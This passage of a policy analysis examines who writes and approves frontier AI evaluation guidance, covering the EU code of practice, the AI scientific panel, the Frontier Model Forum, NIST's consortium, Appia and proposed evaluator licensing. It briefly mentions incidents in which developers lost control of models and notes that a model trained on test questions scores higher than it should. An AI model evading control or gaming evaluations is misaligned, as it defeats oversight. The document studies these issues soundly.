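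The final code keeps external evaluation as the general rule, with two exceptions. A provider can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early for qualified outside evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

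Under this rule, a third-party evaluator would normally take part in the network-intrusion test, but the developer would choose which one. Under the code, evaluators are meant to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, but no number of attempts is set, so whether to make one attempt per network or ten would remain partly a matter of judgement.

The other provision concerns which risks a provider must assess. The second draft's compulsory list included large-scale illegal discrimination, cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The third draft kept the last four but moved discrimination to a list of further risks for providers to consider.

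Civil society participants objected. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) rejected the argument that companies building products on a model are better placed than the model's provider to deal with some of these risks. It argued that the Act requires providers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties others also have. It cited a classification from the benchmark producer MLCommons as evidence that a provider can identify such hazards in practice. CDT (2025) had used the same example in a letter it published in March.

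Members of the European Parliament went further, telling the Commission that narrowing the Act through a code was a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They had helped negotiate the Act, so their view of its intended scope carries some weight, though other legislators may have understood the compromise differently.

The objectors got part of what they wanted. The final code still lists four risks that providers must address, but it also requires them to look systematically for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

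It is much harder to say whose comments caused either change. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes each draft as reflecting the views of around 1,000 stakeholders, but doesn't identify who asked for what. Meta attacked the second draft and the third was narrower, which fits the campaign groups' account. But the drafters may also have decided that discrimination is hard to measure in a model before anyone has built a product with it. They also kept external evaluation, although it is one of the code's more expensive requirements. A published answer to every comment would have let outsiders check whether the drafters treated a developer's objections differently from a charity's.

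### The signatories' taskforce

The thirteen drafters' work ended with the code, and questions about its meaning now go to a Signatory Taskforce, which the signing companies formed and the AI Office chairs. Werner (2026) explains in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that companies that sign the code can choose to join, and that most signatories have done so. The AI Office publishes the list of members.

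In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which wasn't on the list, still has to obey the Act, but the admission rule excludes it from the group that discusses what the code requires.

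The taskforce exchanges views on applying the code, follows new research and may comment on the AI Office's draft guidance. It must meet at least once a year and has met more often. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, dates the first meeting to the end of January. The fourth, on 17 July, dealt partly with model safety and managing systemic risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

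The taskforce has no formal power to change the code, and its comments on guidance don't replace public consultation. But the AI Office began enforcing the rules in August 2026, and many disputes will depend on what words such as "adequate" or "qualified" mean in practice. If the members agree that three attempts per network are normal, an official may find it awkward to insist on ten. Evaluators and hospitals have no right to attend meetings, though the taskforce may seek outside views. The public gets high-level summaries, and the AI Office can omit commercially confidential material from them.

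The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and sends any new version to the signatories, who decide whether to sign it. A company could therefore decline to sign a stricter version, but it would lose an easy way to show compliance, which may be enough to persuade most signatories to sign.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created an advisory panel of scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits it to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Members may not work for an AI provider during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish declarations of interest and update them when their circumstances change.

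This is stricter than anything that applies to JTC 21, but it leaves room for judgement. An expert at an evaluation company isn't herself under contract to a developer, even if developers are her employer's main clients. The regulation also sets no waiting period for people who have left the industry, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Barring former employees would remove a potential bias, but also some of the best knowledge of how developers test their models.

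The panel also has nationality rules. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if suitable people apply, and together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the nationalities of all 60 members. Of these, 49 (82%) come from those countries, with at least one from every EU country. The other 11, one below the maximum, include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one person from China.

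The quotas stop a few countries with large research communities from filling the panel. They also mean that a fourth excellent French evaluator would be passed over for a weaker candidate from elsewhere. The Commission may, however, depart from the country limits if the panel would otherwise lack an area of expertise.

Four of the thirteen people who drafted the code are on the panel: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know what the drafters meant by each clause, which should help the AI Office. They may also be slower than a newcomer to conclude that a clause they wrote was a mistake.

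The panel's tasks include helping develop methods for evaluating models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) says panel members may also carry out evaluations for the Commission. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model by a simple majority (31 votes when all 60 places are filled). The alert allows the Commission to demand information, test the model and require changes. A third of the members can back a request for information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse it.

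Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the Commission, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An expert who investigates a model on her own initiative may therefore have to do it in her spare time. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### The advisory forum

Companies can join the second advisory body, the advisory forum, which covers the whole Act. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications standards body ETSI.

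According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests on the forum, and then balance small firms against larger ones within the commercial part. If "balance" meant equal numbers and all 174 places counted, large companies would have about 43 of them. The Act doesn't require equality, so the Commission has some discretion, as American standards bodies do when they define interest categories.

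The second stage prevents large developers from taking every commercial seat, which the usual one-third ceiling would allow. But a small developer may disagree about testing more sharply with a small evaluator than with a large developer. The forum also has limited influence over the code, because it gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks and does not sign or interpret the text.

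### The taskforce that researchers proposed

None of these three bodies has the job of writing evaluation standards for general-purpose models. While the code was still being drafted, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a body to write them. The standards would have four aims. Results should be free of errors in method (internal validity) and be informative about behaviour outside the test (external validity). Other testers should be able to repeat the evaluation (reproducibility) and run it at a different institution without rebuilding it (portability).

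Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce of technical experts from universities, civil society, auditing firms, regulators and governments. It could sit within the scientific panel, where every member would have to be independent of AI providers, or within the advisory forum, where developers' experts could also join. They thought the taskforce would depend on providers for information in either case, so they wanted the code to commit signatories to giving it documents and access, including access to versions of a model without safety restrictions.

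It would publish updated standards regularly, perhaps every year. It would also approve third-party evaluators, review their fitness, and audit evaluations done by anyone, including the AI Office. Some of its members would come from auditing firms, which creates a conflict of interest because they could help decide which of their competitors may work in the market.

| Body | Can developers' staff be members? | Role in evaluation |
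|---|---|---|
| Proposed taskforce | Only if it sat in the forum | Publish standards, approve evaluators and audit results |
| Signatory Taskforce | Yes, all members are signatory companies | Discuss how to apply the code |
| Scientific panel | No | Help develop methods, and test models for the Commission |
| Advisory forum | Yes, alongside other interests | Advise when asked |

The scientific panel comes closest to the proposal. It has the independence and much of the expertise, but it advises the AI Office and doesn't issue standards under its own name. The Act also doesn't give it the task of approving evaluators, so a provider must judge, under the code's criteria, whether the firm it hires is qualified. The body named "taskforce" has almost the opposite membership.

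The proposal might not have worked better. Paskov and colleagues warned that the taskforce could struggle to match industry salaries or keep up with the technology, and that new requirements could discourage evaluators from entering a field that needs more of them. They also feared that standards might make people think the risks were under control.

### When harmonised standards might replace the code

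The Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems. The Commission doesn't appear to have issued a separate request for general-purpose models. Its page on the code mentioned none in September 2026, though that is only indirect evidence.

Such a request would change who is involved. The Commission would have to consult the advisory forum while preparing it, and a committee such as JTC 21 would then write the standard. A third-party evaluator could join the drafting through a mirror committee, whereas today it can neither sign the code nor join the signatories' taskforce.

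The change would also be slow. European harmonised standards take a little over four years on average, so work that began in January 2027 would produce a usable standard in about April 2031.

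## Who is admitted to the bodies that write frontier testing guidance

Until formal standards for general-purpose models arrive, anyone who tests a frontier model has to rely on guidance. The bodies that write this guidance set their own entry rules. The NIST AI Consortium admits organisations with technical skills. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of governments, and the Frontier Model Forum consists of frontier developers. Members of the Appia Foundation, which began in June 2026, write specifications for checking AI systems.

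| Body | Who drafts | Who approves | How outsiders can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Task groups of members | NIST, then a private standards body | Comment on NIST's drafts |
| International Network | Government AI institutes | The same institutes | Attend some meetings |
| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum, drawing on its member firms | The Forum | Send feedback after publication |
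| Appia Foundation | Members, in working groups | Not covered in its FAQ | Join, or wait for an advisory board |

### First come, first served

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium, widened its purpose to include promoting American AI, and invited new members. Applicants must have relevant technical capabilities and send a letter of interest. NIST accepts complete letters in the order they arrive. Each new member then signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Existing members can stay without reapplying if they sign an amendment accepting the changes.

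Taking applicants in order of arrival stops NIST from favouring a famous developer over a small evaluator. It also means NIST would admit a hundredth software company before a first hospital if the company's letter arrived sooner. NIST's announcement has no balance requirement like ANSI's to correct this. The technical condition also excludes some applicants. A hospital with its own security team would probably meet it, but a patients' group might not, even though its members would bear the risk of an attack.

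The membership has changed since the consortium began. NIST's *AISIC member list* (2024) has 37 organisations under the letters D, E and F, and a later, undated list from NIST has 25. Sixteen of the original 37 are missing from the later list, and four others have joined (treating Danaher and its subsidiary Beckman Coulter as one member). The missing organisations include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Data & Society, ForHumanity and the Free Software Foundation, all non-profits with a record of scrutinising technology companies. But nine of the sixteen are businesses, such as Databricks and DataRobot. Some of the missing organisations may never have signed the consortium's agreement, and the changes may be different under other letters.

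Members work in six task groups. One looks for gaps in evaluation methods, another writes templates for documenting models and tests, and a third, which NIST has restarted, shares ways of measuring chemical and biological risks. The group whose work is closest to formal standards is preparing a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A zero draft is a text that NIST makes as thorough as it can and then submits to a private standards body, which puts the draft through its own procedure.

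A seat in that group is valuable because the receiving committee starts from the group's wording. A company with staff in both can help write a clause at NIST and later defend it through a national delegation in SC 42, the international AI committee. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's places in NIST's consortium, SC 42, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia. OpenAI has good reasons to join all four, since each does a different part of the work, but an evaluation organization with ten staff would struggle to follow two of them.

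NIST's other important text on testing is AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's announcement of the task groups doesn't mention the guide, so consortium members may have no special influence over it. NIST issued it as an "initial public draft", the stage at which the agency normally invites comments from anyone. Other governments have already built on that draft.

### Ten governments and an American draft

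The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Like NIST's consortium, it has since dropped "safety" from its name. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they completed their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which lists the members but gives no criteria for admitting others.

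China, India and Brazil are not members, although several leading developers are based in China. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members. France is a member in its own right and is also represented through the EU, while Germany is represented only through the EU.

Excluding a rival power makes sense when institutes exchange results about a dangerous model, but a public guide contains no such results. To make their guide an international standard, the members will probably have to take it to a body such as SC 42, where China votes.

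The guide is for third-party evaluators, who can't join the Network unless they are government institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the institutes met in Seoul alongside industry leaders and civil society organisations, so evaluators may have had some contact with the members. It doesn't mention a public consultation on the text.

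Much of the guide is based on AI 800-2, a NIST draft. The guide takes three principles of test design from the draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. On many other points, it refers readers to NIST. The American draft therefore became part of ten governments' guidance before NIST had finished it. If NIST changes a section in response to comments, the Network will have to revise its guide or leave evaluators with references that no longer match.

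The guide would only partly help an evaluator running the network-intrusion test. It doesn't cover testing AI agents, testing safeguards or interpreting results, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. Under the guide, testers should record whether the safeguards were on and justify the choice. It warns that the number of attempts affects the score, but doesn't set that number or a pass mark. Two evaluators who recorded what they did could therefore both follow the guide, yet choose different settings and reach opposite verdicts. Ten governments may have found it easier to agree on what testers should disclose than on what results to require.

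The advice on elicitation is more specific. A tester who adjusts prompts until a model does well and then reports its score on the same tasks will overestimate the model. The guide therefore recommends separate sets of tasks, with a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

With only 20 simulated networks, the final result would depend on four to six of them. With ten attempts per network and the safeguards off, the model has about a 65% chance of breaking into each one. If the tester keeps five networks, the model breaks into at least half of them about 77% of the time, compared with 95% if the tester could use all 20. Because of the rule against overestimating a model, the tester would miss this dangerous one in nearly a quarter of tests.

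The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and points out that the absolute number of tasks matters more. A rich laboratory can build more networks, but a small evaluator may not have the money. The guide does not cover what such an evaluator should do first. In a separate article, France's institute has since advised evaluators to identify the decision the result will inform, start with light tests, and go deeper only if those tests find something.

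### Developers only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint projects. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Evaluators, hospitals and most small firms can't qualify, even if they have expertise in testing.

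The Frontier Model Forum's main text on outside testing is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices that member firms use or have considered. In a *confirmation* assessment, outsiders check the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning from results to safety claims. In a *robustness* assessment, they use their own methods, which may include trying to bypass the safeguards. In *supplementation*, they lend the developer expertise or staff it lacks.

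The Forum recommends third-party assessment "where appropriate" and suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. But much of the evidence about that distance comes from the developer's own tests. Suppose a developer makes one attempt per network with the safeguards off, and its model breaks into two of the 20, which appears well below the limit of ten. An outsider who repeats the test will also find about two break-ins, while one who makes ten attempts per network will find about 13. A review of the developer's methods might catch the problem, and the Forum includes such reviews under confirmation, but a developer that asks only for replication won't get one.

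The report acknowledges that full replication is expensive, may expose company secrets and can give different results because models don't behave identically each time. Developers have faced these problems themselves, which is a good reason to have a body where they can share what they have learned. But they also pay for many of the assessments and have to delay products while assessors work, which gives them an interest in limiting assessments. Nobody with the opposite interest had a seat when the Forum decided how much discretion to recommend. The EU's code of practice, drafted by people independent of the companies, makes external evaluation the general rule, with exceptions.

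The Forum also tries to influence public guidance. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) commented on NIST's outline for the TEVV zero draft. It mainly asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. Testers may not know which dangerous abilities to look for in a general-purpose model, whereas a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays takes one kind of input and has a narrow job, so they can specify in advance what might go wrong. The Forum wanted the appendix to draw on its own technical reports, including the one on third-party assessments.

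NIST has since issued separate guidance on language models in AI 800-2, which gives the Forum part of what it wanted, though not in the document it commented on. This is weak evidence that the Forum's letter made a difference, because any agency writing about AI testing at that point would have had reason to cover language models. It is still unclear whether the zero draft will include the appendix. The Forum is on NIST's later membership list, so it will have a second way to seek the appendix if it joins the task group writing that draft.

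The Forum also wanted evaluators to measure "marginal risk", or how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, but this request had less effect on the guidance that followed. The International Network's guide excludes studies that compare a model's help with that of an internet search. The Forum asked NIST to take the finished draft to SC 42 as well. NIST already planned to send zero drafts to private standards bodies, so if this one does go there, the Forum's request will have had little to do with it.

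### Appia's thirteen founders

The Appia Foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Formal standards often state requirements in general terms, and Appia plans to turn these requirements into criteria that an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation (2026) named 13 initial members when it launched the project on 17 June. The table uses the groups from Appia's FAQ.

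| Role | Initial members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in industry, healthcare, networks or payments | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | 46% |
| Supplying models, platforms or computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 31% |
| Testing, assessing or certifying AI | Naaia, Nemko | 15% |
| Insuring AI | Armilla AI | 8% |

The suppliers would just fit within ANSI's usual one-third limit for safety standards, and the users would exceed it. The two groups may have different interests, since a company that buys a model wants the supplier to test it properly. But both sell products that Appia's criteria might cover, and together they hold ten of the 13 places.

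The insurer is an unusual and useful member. If a weak test passes a dangerous system, the system's insurer may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to want accurate tests. It has much less reason to care about losses its policies exclude.

Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, argued at the launch that people deserve to know that the systems deciding on their loans, jobs and children's schools meet criteria "that hold up to scrutiny". None of the founding members represents those people. Appia plans to form an advisory board where academics, governments and civil society could comment but probably not vote.

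Organisations join Appia as steering, general or contributing members. General members help set the direction of all the work, while contributing members take part in particular projects. All members may join the working groups that write the specifications. The FAQ encourages new organisations to join as general or contributing members, but not as steering members. It doesn't give the fees or voting rules, or name the companies on the Steering Committee, which will decide whether Appia should run its own certification schemes.

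The Joint Development Foundation, Appia's legal host, also hosts another project whose *Project Charter* requires the Steering Committee to approve new members. The foundation mostly checks that the project keeps to its non-profit purpose and policies, so it wouldn't correct an unbalanced membership. If Appia's charter has similar terms, its first steering members could choose who joins them, but the charter may be less restrictive.

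Appia has published a white paper but is still drafting its specifications, which will be free to use. In its FAQ, Appia urges companies to join early, while the criteria are "still taking form", because it says the next few months of work will shape the field for years. That is probably good advice for companies, but outsiders will miss the chance to influence the criteria at this stage.

The plan for "evidence pass-through" makes the decisions of Appia's members more consequential. A developer would test its model once, and every company building on the model could reuse the evidence, though each would remain responsible for its own part. If 400 small firms use the same model, this could spare them from each repeating the same test. But if Appia's members had settled on one attempt per network when ten were necessary, all 400 products would rely on the same inadequate test. Nemko Digital,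 part of a founding member that sells testing services, stresses that meeting the specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status". Large customers could still require them in contracts, which would bind suppliers that never joined Appia.

According to the FAQ, some of the specifications may become formal standards if other bodies adopt them. Appia's legal host has done this before. In 2020, ISO and IEC published its OpenChain specification, on open-source licences, through a fast procedure for texts that outside groups have already written. In that procedure, national bodies vote on the complete document but do not draft it.

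### Could evaluators write their own standards?

Third-party evaluators have an interest in guidance on their own work. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser on the EU's scientific panel, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that is developing standards for AI audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that he and more than 30 other researchers published a framework for such audits at the same time. Brundage told the magazine that companies were working out the norms by themselves and that nobody was forcing them to use outside experts.

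A body made up only of evaluators would have the opposite bias to the Frontier Model Forum, because its members sell testing. Established evaluation firms might also set qualifications that newcomers couldn't meet and justify them as protecting quality.

Such a body would still depend on developers, because they control access to their models. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that the access an evaluator receives shapes its entire method. An evaluator can't follow a standard that requires testing without safeguards if the developer refuses to switch them off.

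Evaluators depend on developers for money too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable funding unpredictable and too small. It proposes a common fund, to which the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would contribute first. An evaluator could then fail one company's model without losing its main client. But if the companies also chose which evaluators received grants, a firm known for harsh verdicts might lose funding from all of them at once.

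### Who would license the evaluators

A federal proposal would move these decisions to a government agency. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 813, the draft would have a Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations", a term that SB 813 also uses. NIST already has a centre of that name, and the Act would give it a basis in statute. The Center would set the organisations' qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, and could suspend or revoke a licence.

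Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year and give it prompt access to staff, records and unredacted documents. The results would go to the Center, which could refer a case to the Attorney General. Common federal standards of practice would make it harder for a developer to find an evaluator with lenient methods.

The proposal was still a discussion draft when the analyst described it on 1 July 2026, so Congress didn't yet have a bill to vote on. The summary mentions no committee or reserved seats. The Center would need a source for its standards of practice, and AI 800-2 and the consortium's zero draft would be readily available. If the Center used them, a company that had helped write them would have influenced the licensing rules without sitting on a licensing board.

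Some developers also want a stronger federal role. OpenAI has called for a strengthened Center and a durable national framework. In a June 2026 framework, Anthropic asked for published standards for evaluators and suggested exploring licences. It also wants public or pooled funding so that no evaluator has a financial interest in the developer. These are serious proposals, but a large developer may also prefer one national rulebook to fifty state ones for reasons unrelated to safety.

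Guidance can quickly acquire legal weight, as it may in Illinois. The state's legislature passed SB 315, which would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The auditor would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI auditors have very few, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have called the field "virtually non-existent". An auditor in Illinois might well turn to the Frontier Model Forum's report or, once they exist, to Appia's specifications. Developers' descriptions of their own practices could then help determine whether those developers had obeyed the law.

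### What secrecy, security and speed can justify

There is a reasonable case for restricting membership. An engineer who explains exactly how her company's model got past its safeguards gives useful information to a standards group, but also to her competitors and perhaps to criminals. She will speak more freely in a small group. The test material also needs protection, because a model trained on the questions will score better than it should.

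Much of this is a reason to keep files confidential more than a reason to restrict membership. In an article for the International Network, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method openly but withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks. A committee could do the same by publishing the number of attempts, the pass mark and the reasons for it, while keeping the 20 simulated networks private. Outsiders could also join under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's framework proposes something similar for evaluators, who would have to protect trade secrets and national security information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including criticism of the developer.

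Committees can't always discuss test methods without sensitive details about particular models. To judge whether ten attempts at a test are enough, for example, members may need to hear how a particular model behaved on the seventh. A body needs to vet anyone who joins these discussions, but people who don't work for developers can pass too. OpenAI reports that tests by the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems, so at least some outsiders can handle sensitive access. Strict security favours large evaluators, however, because they can afford protected offices and staff with clearances.

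The Frontier Model Forum has published quickly. It announced its series of technical reports on 22 April 2025 and published the fourth on 4 August, 15 weeks later. The International Network took 20 months from its founding to complete its first guide, about as long as JTC 21 took to produce EN 18286 through an open working group and public procedures. These comparisons are rough, because the Forum was mostly describing what its members already did and the Network had other work. Still, the Network is also small, with ten governments, which suggests that the Forum was quick because its members had similar interests and a modest aim, as well as because there were few of them.

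Because the Forum's members have similar interests, none of them has a reason to raise certain objections. A hospital might ask why the simulated networks have no old machines, and a small firm might ask who pays for 200 runs. The Forum invites feedback, but only after its members have chosen the categories and the default answers. It has also recommended its reports to NIST as a source for a wider standard. If NIST used them, a company outside the Forum would be commenting on a standard already based on the members' practices.

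The Forum's 15-week timeline is an advantage when a new kind of model appears and evaluators need guidance within months. While the Forum's reports remain advice, few outsiders have much reason to complain. They have a stronger claim to a say once a legislature, a licensing agency or a large customer requires the same practices. NIST's zero drafts can give them one in principle, because a limited group writes the text and a private standards body then reopens it under its own rules. This works only if that body is willing to rewrite what it receives. JTC 21's experts argued over ISO/IEC 42001 for more than a year before Europe got its own text.
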